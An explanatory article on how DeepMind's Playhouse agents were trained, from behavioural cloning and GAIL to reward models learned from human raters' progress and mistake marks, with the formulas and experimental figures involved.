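# Reward models trained on human judgments in DeepMind's Playhouse agents

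## The Playhouse and the problem of scoring open-ended tasks

The Playhouse agents are computer programs that control a robot in a simulated house and follow typed English requests. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, developed them between 2020 and 2022. They can fetch a toy, build a tower or answer a question about the colour of a chair. They learned the basics by copying recordings of people, then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training strengthens behaviour that earns a high numerical score. A short piece of code can calculate that score in a board game, but nobody could write such code for the Playhouse. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team therefore collected human judgments of recorded behaviour, trained a neural network to predict them, and used the network's output as the score.

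### A ball, a box and the word "close"

DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), an article for general readers, gives the example of asking an agent to "put the ball close to the box". The obvious scoring program gives more points the closer the ball is to the box. Dropping the ball into the box would then score highest, though the speaker probably wanted it beside the box. If the programmer rules that out, the ball might still end up on the lid, or wedged behind the box where nobody can reach it. The programmer has to anticipate each of these cases and write another rule for it.

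The wording of a request varies too. "Move the ball over by the box" and "the ball should be next to that box" express the same wish. People would also accept many ways of fulfilling it. The ball could end up to the left or right of the box, it could be carried or rolled, and perhaps the box could even be pushed over to the ball. Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the same points about asking someone "to set a cup down near you". A usable scoring program has to handle all the phrasings and ways of complying, ignore the colour of the cup, and apply some definition of "near".

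The team had written a rule for "near" two years earlier, for a test in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) that used instructions of the form "Put an X near a Y". Every X started more than a metre from every Y, and the program awarded a point if an X came within one metre of a Y at any moment in the next two minutes. People who took this test, without feedback on their scores, passed only 65% of the time. Some of those failures may have been ordinary slips, but the team also saw that the programmed definition of success did not always match people's own sense of when they had finished. As written, the rule also wrongly gives the point to a player who carries the ball past the box and drops it on the far side of the room.

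Tasks that look simpler have the same problem, as Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues (2021) found in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. When an agent names a colour, "blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be right, and the programmer has to list every acceptable answer beforehand. For lifting, the programmer has to choose what height counts, and a height that suits a mug makes little sense for a table. Correcting the scoring rule for counting questions could shift the scores by up to 30%.

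*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the question "Who won this game of Go?" with the question "What are you looking at?" A program can answer the first by counting the stones on the board, but a good answer to the second depends on who is talking, the size and shape of the objects around them, and even whether the speaker is joking.

The claim that no program can do the scoring is strong for the whole range of requests but weaker for any single one. People passed the team's hand-coded test of lifting 93% of the time, so a careful programmer can write a roughly accurate test for a narrow task. But the players in the 2021 recordings typed 778,808 different instructions, which is too many to write rules for.

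A faulty rule also does more damage in training than in testing, because it shapes the agent's behaviour instead of just giving researchers a wrong number. Reinforcement learning on the one-metre rule would strengthen a quick pass by the box just as much as a careful placement beside it. The team expected rewards with such flaws to produce less robust and less natural behaviour, which is the main reason it looked for a reward that came from people.

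### The Playroom and the Playhouse

The team built its simulated rooms in Unity, a game engine. Working in simulation avoided the difficulties of robot hardware and made it easy to record a lot of play quickly.

The 2020 version, the Playroom, was a single L-shaped room, and the software generated a new one for every episode. The two longest walls were six to ten metres long. Up to eight shelves hung on the walls, two to four pieces of furniture stood against them, and small objects lay on the floor and on the furniture. There were 23 kinds of small object, such as rubber ducks, mugs, helicopters and headphones, and ten kinds of furniture, all in ten possible colours and three sizes. Because of the bend in the L, a player could not always see the whole room from one spot.

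In 2021 the Playhouse replaced the Playroom. It has several adjoining rooms, including a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and contains hundreds of recognisable objects that are rearranged each time. Requests can therefore involve finding the right room, as when one person told an agent to "Lift boat in pantry". A Playroom episode lasted at most two minutes and centred on one request, whereas a Playhouse episode lasts five minutes and, in the 2021 recordings, included about four requests.

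Every player, human or agent, controls an avatar, a virtual robot that can move, look around, grab and turn objects, and send typed messages to the other player. People control it with a mouse and keyboard, and the agent's actions largely resemble those controls. The agent also receives much the same information as a person at a screen, namely a picture from the robot's viewpoint and the text of the conversation.

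### Setters, solvers and language games

Each episode has two players. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. The agents first learned from recordings in which people played both parts. When the team later collected feedback on its agents, a person was the setter and the agent was the solver.

The team called these exchanges language games, a term it took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a prompted game, the setter sees a short prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", then explores and makes up a request that fits the prompt and the surroundings. A modifier may also constrain the wording, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". For people playing with agents in 2022, there were 15 prompts for instructions, ten for questions, and ten modifiers, one of which banned the words "bed", "door" and "window". In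 a free-form game, the setter chooses the request without a prompt.

People left to themselves tend to fall into a few habits and skip simple requests that an agent needs to master before it can manage harder ones. Fixed scripts would avoid this, but the researchers would then have to foresee everything people might want, which is as impossible as writing the scoring rules. A prompt steers the setter towards a type of task and lets them improvise the rest.

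One Playroom recording shows how much a prompt leaves open. A setter with the lifting prompt was looking at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard near it. The episode counted as a success, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. A program that checked for the aeroplane would have failed the solver for following the instruction as written.

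Playhouse episodes can be more open-ended. In one that Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) published with *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, the setter had the solver put a television on a ledge beside an orange pot and place two chairs facing it, then invited the solver to watch. When the setter asked what was on, the solver typed "Trees and pond". In a free-form instruction from the same collection, the setter asked the solver to take any object and knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock, "or somewhere near it". Even the setter had no exact end point in mind for the ball.

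### Policies, rewards and the Bradley-Terry formula

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and read so far in the episode. In the Playhouse agents, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the policy by adjusting the network's parameters.

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the policy on recordings of people. At each moment of a recording, the algorithm raises the probability of the action the person took. The agent never acts in the house during this training, and the method needs no score. Its weakness is that it weights every moment equally, so a second of idle walking counts as much as the second in which the player grabs the right object.

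In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent receives a number called the reward at each step, and the algorithm makes actions more probable when they lead to a higher total reward. A program normally computes the reward, for example by checking whether the agent won a game of StarCraft. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgments to compute the reward instead. Training an agent this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

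Human judgments often come as comparisons. A grade out of ten depends on each judge's private scale, while a choice between two things does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip they preferred. To turn such choices into numbers they used a model that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score, its utility *U*, and makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B depend on the difference between the two utilities:

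$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If clip A has a utility of 2 and clip B a utility of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so judges should choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal utilities give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Utilities of 102 and 101 would also give 73 in 100, so comparisons determine the differences between utilities but not their absolute level.

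Nobody observes the utilities directly. The network has to find values that make the recorded choices probable, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the canonical way to build a reward model. For each comparison the training minimises a penalty:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(U(\text{preferred}) - U(\text{other})\big)$$

In the example, the network receives a penalty of about 0.31 if the judge picks A, which it already rated higher, and about 1.31 if the judge picks B. The larger penalty produces a larger update, which raises B's utility and lowers A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can also assign a utility to behaviour that no judge has seen, though that utility may not be reliable.

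This formula works well when both clips in a pair show attempts at the same task. Two free-form Playhouse episodes usually differ in their rooms, conversations and requests, and the team found them too dissimilar to compare. So it kept the formula but had people compare earlier and later moments of a single episode.

### Four papers and a five-step recipe

The work appeared in four papers. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, from December 2020, introduced the Playroom and its language games and trained agents chiefly by imitation. In December 2021 *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* moved to the Playhouse and presented MIA, the Multimodal Interactive Agent, whose training used no reward and which became the starting point for what followed. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (May 2022) dealt with measurement, and proposed a test in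 which agents continue recorded situations and people grade the results. Human feedback entered the training in November 2022, with *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its recipe has five steps:

1. Train an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of people playing with people.
2. Let people play the setter with this agent as the solver, and record the episodes.
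3. Have human raters watch some of the recordings and mark the moments at which the solver made progress or went wrong.
4. Train a reward model on the marks.
5. Train the agent further by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.

Imitation comes before feedback because an untrained agent moves at random and types nonsense, which gives raters almost nothing to approve of. The team calculated in 2020 that if an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success. An agent that already does many things passably produces both good and bad moments, and a reward model can learn from the difference between them. Steps two to five can be repeated with the improved agent in place of the old one. In live play with people, agents that had gone through all five steps succeeded more often than agents trained by imitation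 alone.

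## The starting agent, trained by imitating human players

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives two reasons for training the agent to imitate people before asking anyone to judge it. Judgments of an agent that nearly always fails provide very little information, and an unskilled agent rarely reaches the situations in which it most needs practice.

### Why imitation came first

Suppose a rater watches an episode and records only success or failure. The information this verdict carries about the agent's behaviour cannot exceed the verdict's entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome was beforehand:

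$$I(B;Y) \le H(Y)$$

*B* is the behaviour, *Y* is the verdict, *I* is the information one carries about the other, and *H* is the entropy. A verdict can carry up to 1 bit if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A rater would need nearly 90 verdicts on the weaker agent to supply as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time. Untrained agents in the Playroom succeeded about 0% of the time.

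Raters could instead compare two failed attempts and pick the less bad one. The team accepted that this would give an untrained agent something to learn from. But they predicted, from theory rather than measurement, that the agent would go long stretches without visible improvement and that people would have to watch many more episodes. The calculation also assumes all-or-nothing verdicts, but the marks that raters placed in 2022 could credit an agent for picking up the right object even if the agent later dropped it.

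The other argument rests on a theorem called the performance difference lemma. It compares an expert π\*, here a skilled human player, with an agent π:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

*V* is the average total reward that the expert or the agent achieves. π\*(*s*) is how often the expert is in situation *s*, and π\*(*a*|*s*) and π(*a*|*s*) are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose action *a* there. *Q* is the total reward that follows if the agent takes action *a* and then acts as usual. The gap in performance depends on how much more often the expert picks good actions than the agent does, in the situations the expert is usually in.

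For example, a good player might spend a tenth of an episode holding the ball beside the box and put it down there with probability 0.9, while the agent would put it down with probability 0.1. If putting the ball down is worth 1 point and everything else is worth 0, this situation adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.08 to the gap.

An untrained agent rarely ends up holding the ball beside the box, because getting there already takes skill. It therefore neither practises the next move nor receives feedback on it. Recordings of people help because they contain these situations and show what a person did in them. If the agent's probabilities match the expert's in all these situations, every difference in the formula is zero, and so is the gap.

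No agent matches people exactly, though. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use the same lemma with the roles of expert and learner exchanged. In the notation above, and leaving out their index for time steps, it becomes:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

The gap is the same, but the sum is over the situations that the *agent* gets into, which the recordings may not cover. An agent that turns the wrong way may end up in a corner where no human player ever stood, and then make a worse mistake. In the classical analysis, which the team cited in 2020, such compounding errors can make the loss grow with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss.

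Viano and colleagues report that newer theory qualifies this result. If the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately, plain cloning does as well as methods in which the expert also corrects the learner's own attempts. Their method, which combines such corrections with estimates of each action's value, had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. A modest network that copies hundreds of different people probably cannot represent their behavior accurately, so compounding errors remain a reasonable worry for the Playhouse.

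DeepMind still starts with imitation. In *SIMA 2* (2025), its SIMA Team first trained an agent on recorded gameplay, mostly from people, in environments that included the Playhouse. The agent then improved in new environments using tasks and rewards from Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Unlike the Playhouse agents, it was built on a pretrained Gemini model, so it did not have to learn language and vision from the recordings.

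### How MIA turns images and text into actions

MIA, the imitation-trained agent for the Playhouse, is a neural network with about 57 million parameters. It processes each observation in five steps:

1. It receives a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels from the robot's viewpoint, and the text of the conversation split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.
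2. A ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, converts the image into 432 vectors, one for each patch of a grid laid over the picture.
3. A multimodal transformer processes the image vectors and the text vectors together. Each vector can draw on all the others, so the network can connect the word "duck" with the patches that show a duck.
4. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that keeps an internal record from one observation to the next, adds what happened earlier. Without a memory, the agent would have no trace of a ball it saw in another room.
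5. Separate output networks use the result to choose movements and, if the agent is going to type something, words.

MIA receives 3.75 observations a second and chooses eight movement actions for each, or 30 actions a second. It carries out all eight before receiving another image, so it moves for about a quarter of a second at a time without visual feedback. The 2020 agent used a coarser image grid, with only 30 vectors, and chose one movement action per observation. MIA performed worse when the team gave it the coarser grid or removed its eight-action output. When trained on the old Playroom recordings, MIA beat the 2020 cloning agent by 20% on average in scripted tests, even though the older agent had received extra information from the simulator during training.

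The team could not explain why choosing eight actions at once helped so much, but suggested three possible reasons. Images a quarter of a second apart may differ enough to be worth learning from, whereas consecutive frames look nearly identical but may call for different actions. Starting a recording at any of its first eight frames also yields slightly different training examples from the same data, which may have helped. Finally, the network may have learned reusable sequences of movements that it only needs to trigger.

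Robotics researchers call this technique action chunking and have since studied it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that chunking makes cloned policies more stable and so limits compounding errors. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They predicted a person's actions best from what the person had seen ten steps earlier. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well on these tasks as one that chose a whole chunk.

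In other settings, the delay did not explain the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues found that a chunking network in those settings behaves like a group of policies working from observations of different ages, which makes it more robust. This second effect seems more likely for MIA, because its memory already gives it access to older observations, but nobody has tested this in the Playhouse.

### Two training losses and three years of play

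The loss for behavioural cloning, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L_{BC} = -\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$$

averaged over the recordings. Here *o*≤*t* stands for everything the player had seen and read up to time *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* for what the player did next. If the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

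This loss provides few lessons about the meaning of words. In the 2020 recordings, a typical episode had typed text at only one of roughly 2,000 time steps, and an agent trained by cloning alone learned to speak very poorly. So the team added a contrastive loss, which trains the network to tell whether an image and an instruction belong together. The 2020 version was

$$L_{match} = -\sum_{n,t} \Big[\ln D(v_{n,t},\, l_n) + \ln\big(1 - D(v_{n,t},\, l_{m})\big)\Big]$$

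*D* is the network's estimate of the probability that an image *v* and an instruction *l* come from the same episode. The first term pairs an image from episode *n* with its own instruction, and the second pairs it with the instruction from another episode *m*. The loss is low when *D* is near 1 for the true pairs and near 0 for the false ones. A player asked to lift a red robot will usually end up looking at something red, so the network can do well only by learning what the words refer to. This training signal is available at every time step and requires no human labeling.

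The 2020 agents had another auxiliary loss, which trained the network to predict whether, for instance, a yellow duck was in view. The simulator supplied the correct answers. MIA used only the cloning loss and a contrastive loss like the one above.

The Playhouse recordings amounted to 2.94 years of play between people. The training set contained 275,676 episodes, and an instruction took about 39 seconds on average. The earlier Playroom collection had 610,608 shorter episodes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives its length as about two years of interaction, while DeepMind's article on the work gives "more than a year". At an average of 55 seconds per episode, the Playroom recordings come to 1.06 years, so the two-year figure probably counts the setter's and the solver's time separately.

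MIA would have benefited from even more data. The team trained networks of four sizes, from 5 to 121 million parameters, on amounts of data ranging from a sixteenth of the collection to all of it. Larger networks and more data both led to more success with people. Teaching a trained agent a new skill took much less data. After about an hour of demonstrations, MIA could follow the unfamiliar instruction to clear a surface nearly as well as it ever would. For an unfamiliar object, a drum, it needed less than 12 hours of demonstrations.

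In one test from 2020, an agent handled a new combination of familiar things without any demonstrations of it. The team removed about 23,000 episodes containing orange ducks from the training data, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The resulting agent lifted orange ducks and named their colour almost as well as an agent trained on all the data. This ability matters in the later stages because people playing with an agent will often ask for combinations missing from its training data.

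### A reward for resembling people

The best agents of 2020 had already used reinforcement learning, with a reward that required no human judgments. The method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network called the discriminator to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The agent earns reward when the discriminator takes its behaviour for a person's:

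$$r = -\ln(1 - D)$$

*D* is now the probability that the discriminator assigns to "human". The reward is about 0.11 at *D* = 0.1, 0.69 at *D* = 0.5, and 2.3 at *D* = 0.9. The two networks train together, so the reward keeps changing. As the agent acts more like a human, the discriminator has to find subtler differences between them.

GAIL addresses the weakness of cloning shown in the second form of the lemma. Because the agent acts in the simulator during training, it can learn to return from unfamiliar situations to ones that people are usually in. In the Playroom, the discriminator received about a second of images along with the text, but not the agent's actions. It therefore rewarded the agent for being in humanlike situations, and the agent learned what to do in them through cloning.

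The instructions came from a second copy of the agent playing setter. The full version also used setter replay, which repeats a human setter's recorded actions. The discriminator took images as input, so it could easily have learned to recognise individual recordings by an incidental patch of colour. To prevent this, the team randomly cropped, rotated and shifted the images and also trained the discriminator on the matching task. Even so, if the discriminator failed to recognise new recordings of people as human, that was an early sign that the agent would behave badly.

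One experiment shows how much GAIL depended on cloning. The team collected 40,498 successful human episodes in which the instruction was to put a particular object on the bed. An agent trained by GAIL without cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour, even with the auxiliary losses. An agent trained by cloning alone put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Cloning and GAIL together worked reasonably well, and adding the auxiliary losses worked best. The task was narrow and the reward was not a human judgment, but the experiment is direct evidence that reinforcement learning in these rooms needed a competent agent to start from.

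The same order held for the full range of Playroom requests. Raters watched recordings of the agents as solvers and judged whether they had done what the setter asked:

| Training | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% |
| Cloning, auxiliary losses and GAIL | 47% |
| All of these and setter replay | 57% |
| Human players, for comparison | over 90% |

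The statistical margins on the agents' figures are about one percentage point. They account for chance in the choice of episodes but not for differences between training runs, and the team trained only two copies of each agent and kept the better one. Even so, differences between training runs alone are unlikely to explain gaps of ten points or more. In live play with human setters, the full agent reached 59%.

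The team also checked whether the discriminator had learned to use the instructions. In one episode the setter asked for the white robot on the bed, and the discriminator gave reward at several points, especially when the agent handled the robot. The researchers then changed "white" to "red" in the instruction and reran the discriminator on the same images. There was no red robot in the room, and most of the reward disappeared. (The paper's figure caption has "blue" instead of "red".) Some reward remained at the start, before the instruction arrived, when a waiting agent and a waiting person look much the same.

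So the discriminator's output depended on whether the behaviour fitted the words, at least in this episode. The team published only this one example, and we can't tell from it how often the discriminator would detect a wrong colour, let alone a subtler mistake. Even a perfect discriminator would reward the agent only for acting as people do, so if players often dropped things, the agent would be rewarded for dropping them too.

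### MIA's results and the limits of copying

MIA was trained without GAIL. In live play, people judged more than 70% of its interactions successful. The abstract of the 2021 paper gives 75% for interactions with people who were not trying to trip the agent up, but the body gives a success rate of over 70% and puts this at 75% of the rate for human solvers. Abramson and colleagues give the same account in their article for general readers, so the 75% in the abstract is most likely the ratio. If so, human solvers succeeded at least 93% of the time.

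In scripted tests, MIA was best at going to places and lifting things, and weaker at counting and at placing one object next to another. It also did things the researchers had not planned for, such as asking a clarifying question when an instruction was ambiguous. An agent at this level succeeds often enough for feedback to be informative. At a success rate of 70%, a judgment of success or failure can carry up to 0.88 bits of information, about 77 times as much as at a success rate of one in a thousand.

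Cloning copies whatever is in the recordings, including misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention. Raters judged 93% of the human instruction-following episodes from 2020 successful, but the cloning loss does not train the agent to prefer these to the 7% that failed.

Because the loss also weights every moment equally, routine moments easily outweigh the decisive ones. A 39-second instruction spans about 146 of MIA's observations, and the choice between the right toy and the wrong one may depend on just one of them. In 2020 the team made some corrections by hand, shortening stretches in which the player did nothing and multiplying the loss on typed words by 50. But these adjustments depend on the type of action, not on whether it mattered to the task.

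As a result, an agent can become better at predicting people without becoming better at helping them, or vice versa. The 2020 agents trained with GAIL predicted human actions in new recordings less accurately than those trained without it, yet completed more tasks. When the team stopped training MIA at the point where its loss on new recordings was lowest, the agent did worse with people than one trained for longer.

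In the follow-up work, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, success at putting one object next to another stopped improving after about 700,000 network updates, even with further cloning. More recordings might have raised it, since MIA improved with more data. But they would still have shown ordinary players, and DeepMind noted that agents trained on such play do not reliably take shortcuts or handle objects more skilfully than the average person.

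## How people marked progress and mistakes in recorded episodes

Behavioural cloning gives every moment of a recording equal weight, so the team asked human raters to mark the moments that mattered. Each mark is one click at a point in the video, positive for progress or negative for a mistake. Researchers had previously trained agents on other kinds of judgment, in which raters graded an episode or compared it with another.

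### The trouble with comparisons and scores

A person can easily compare two summaries of the same text, but two free-form Playhouse episodes have too little in common to compare this way. If one solver answers three easy questions and another builds most of a tower, a rater has no sensible way to decide which did better.

The team considered asking people to repeat an interaction, with the agent acting differently the second time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons against this. In settings such as robotics, it is hard to restore the surroundings exactly. Long interactions also diverge even from identical starts, so their later parts are no longer comparable.

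Christiano and colleagues had used clips of one to two seconds, and short clips would be easier to compare. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes clip length as a difficult choice, since shorter clips give more detailed feedback but require people to judge more of them. A two-second clip from a typical 39-second Playhouse instruction would often show a robot crossing a room, but not whether it was the right room.

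A person can score a single episode by itself, but the scale is arbitrary, and researchers have disagreed about what a score means. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent live and sends positive or negative signals, for example by pressing buttons. The program learns to predict the signal for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered the long-term effects. It also ignores periods without a signal, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

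Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested a version of this idea with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, others a mediocre one that took a detour, and others a good one. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. Individual scores varied widely, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

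MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed a method, COACH, that treats a score as an estimate of the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of action *a* is how much more total reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour in situation *s*. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, its usual behaviour is worth about 1 (*V* ≈ 1), so the middle action has an advantage of +1. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, *V* is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of −1.

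*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to raw images in the three-dimensional game Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original algorithm can learn sub-optimal behaviour even when the feedback represents the advantage. They proposed a variant that avoids this.

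Live feedback also arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues note that people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. At MIA's speed, that delay would span 6 to 24 movement actions. A rater with a recording can go back and click on the right moment.

Playhouse marks combine features of comparisons and scores. The rater judges a single episode, as in TAMER, but the team treated a positive mark as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it. Both moments come from the same house and conversation, and the rater doesn't need to put a number on the difference. The dog experiment is still a reason for caution, because even the sign of people's feedback depended on what they had seen earlier. Playhouse raters judged progress towards a stated instruction, which probably made their standards steadier, but the team did not report testing this.

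### Reward sketching on a robot arm

DeepMind researchers had already found that people judge moments within an episode more consistently than they assign numbers. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues asked people to watch video of a robot arm and draw a curve of its progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Annotators moved through the video as they drew and could label hundreds of frames a minute.

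Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but often disagreed about the overall height of the curve. One person might draw a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 where another drew one from 0.5 to 0.9. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model mainly on the order of the frames, using this penalty:

$$L_{rank} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\} \quad \text{whenever } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2$$

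If an annotator's sketch was clearly higher at frame *q* than at frame *t*, the reward model's output had to be at least 0.1 higher for *q* to avoid a penalty. Outputs of 0.50 for *q* and 0.45 for *t* would give a penalty of 0.05. Another part of the loss used the top of the scale, which the interface reserved for frames where the robot had achieved its goal.

With familiar objects, a real robot trained on the resulting rewards lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked one on a red object in 60%, although each figure comes from only ten starting positions. Each task needed its own reward model, with between 585 and 1,201 sketched episodes.

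Sketching a curve would be awkward in the Playhouse, where an episode includes about four instructions. Raters would have to restart the curve with each new instruction and draw the uneventful stretches too. With marks, they can skip to the moments when something happens.

Some tasks suit neither method. Cabi and colleagues mention walking, which repeats the same movements, and tasks in which speed matters. For one Playhouse prompt, the setter had to ask for one object to be pushed around with another. A rater can mark when the pushing starts, but after that no moment is obviously closer to the goal than the one before.

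### What the raters saw and marked

The interface showed the video from the solver's viewpoint, together with the dialogue. Raters moved the mouse left or right to scan backwards or forwards, and clicked to place a mark. Under the written guidelines, they were supposed to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing one, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction.

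The guidelines illustrated this with the instruction to "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom":

| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| The solver picks up the orange duck | The solver picks up something else |
| It moves into the bedroom | It wanders into a different room |
| It places the duck on the shelf | It puts the duck somewhere else |
| | It says random, irrelevant words |
| | It knocks over other objects |

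These examples still leave a lot to the rater's judgment. If the duck is in the living room, the solver has to go there before going to the bedroom, and the rater has to decide whether it is searching or wandering aimlessly. The rule about knocking things over covers a wish the setter did not state. A program that only checked whether the duck was on the shelf would ignore anything the solver knocked over on the way.

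Raters were to judge every utterance by the solver. If the setter asked whether there was a purple rocket in the room, and there was one, "Yes" earned a positive mark and "No" a negative one. A relevant clarifying question also earned a positive mark. In one example, the setter asks for a ball in a box, the solver asks whether to use the white or the red one, and the setter chooses red. If the solver then replies "Three beds", that reply earns a negative mark. If the instructions hadn't given credit for clarifying questions, raters might have treated them as delays, and training could have discouraged the agent from asking them.

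Raters saw only what the solver saw, so they may have struggled to judge some answers. For example, if a solver never turned towards the rocket and wrongly answered "No" to a question about it, the video might contain no evidence of the mistake.

In one published example, a setter told the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters gave positive marks when the agent picked up the roll and when it put the roll in the right place, and negative marks for setbacks such as dropping it on the floor.

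### Episodes with people, agents and a co-pilot

The marked episodes came from three kinds of play. In human-human episodes, the solver is usually competent, so the recordings contain long stretches of good behaviour. They can also give a reward model examples of skills the agent does not yet have.

Human-agent episodes show the agent's own mistakes, which is useful because a reward model can score behaviour reliably only if that behaviour resembles what people have already judged. Cabi and colleagues found that their early reward models sometimes gave high rewards for undesired behaviour. They had people sketch rewards for some of those episodes, then retrained the model. It typically took two or three rounds of this before the model's predictions were satisfactory.

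In human-agent-human episodes, a second person acts as co-pilot, watching from the agent's viewpoint and taking over the avatar when the agent clearly fails. The co-pilot then completes the task and returns control. During a takeover, the software suppresses the agent's actions and feeds it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own. This keeps the agent's internal record consistent with what the avatar has done.

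These episodes show how to recover from mistakes that human players might rarely make. For example, an agent may carry the wrong toy to the wrong room, and the co-pilot then has to start from there. A rater can mark both the error and the correction under the same instruction. The team also recorded who was in control at each moment, which helped it find difficult situations for later tests. The published total combines the three kinds of episode, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

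### Five million marks, mostly from single raters

Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. At five minutes each, they amount to about three and a half years of play. DeepMind reports that the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction between people and agents, so raters marked at most about a seventh of it.

Each episode had 1.2 raters on average, so each rater placed about 12 marks per episode. If the marked episodes had as many instructions as the human recordings in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, each rater placed about three marks per instruction, which matches the number of positive events in the duck example.

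Most moments therefore have no mark, which may mean that nothing important happened or that the rater missed it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which different instructions changed what trainers meant when they gave no feedback. The Playhouse team asked raters to mark conspicuous progress and conspicuous errors, so an unmarked stretch most likely means that the rater saw nothing notable.

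Episodes had an average of 1.2 raters, so roughly 80% or more had only one. The marks on those episodes can't be compared with a second person's. Up to about 73,000 episodes had at least two raters, enough to measure disagreement, but the team did not publish an agreement rate. It showed one episode with marks from six people.

Calculating an agreement rate would take some care, because two raters may click half a second apart on the same event, or one may mark a small step that the other considers too minor. The closest available figure is for the simpler task of judging whether a recorded attempt succeeded. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people did this with close to 90% accuracy. Marking also involves choosing which moments to judge, so it may well be less consistent.

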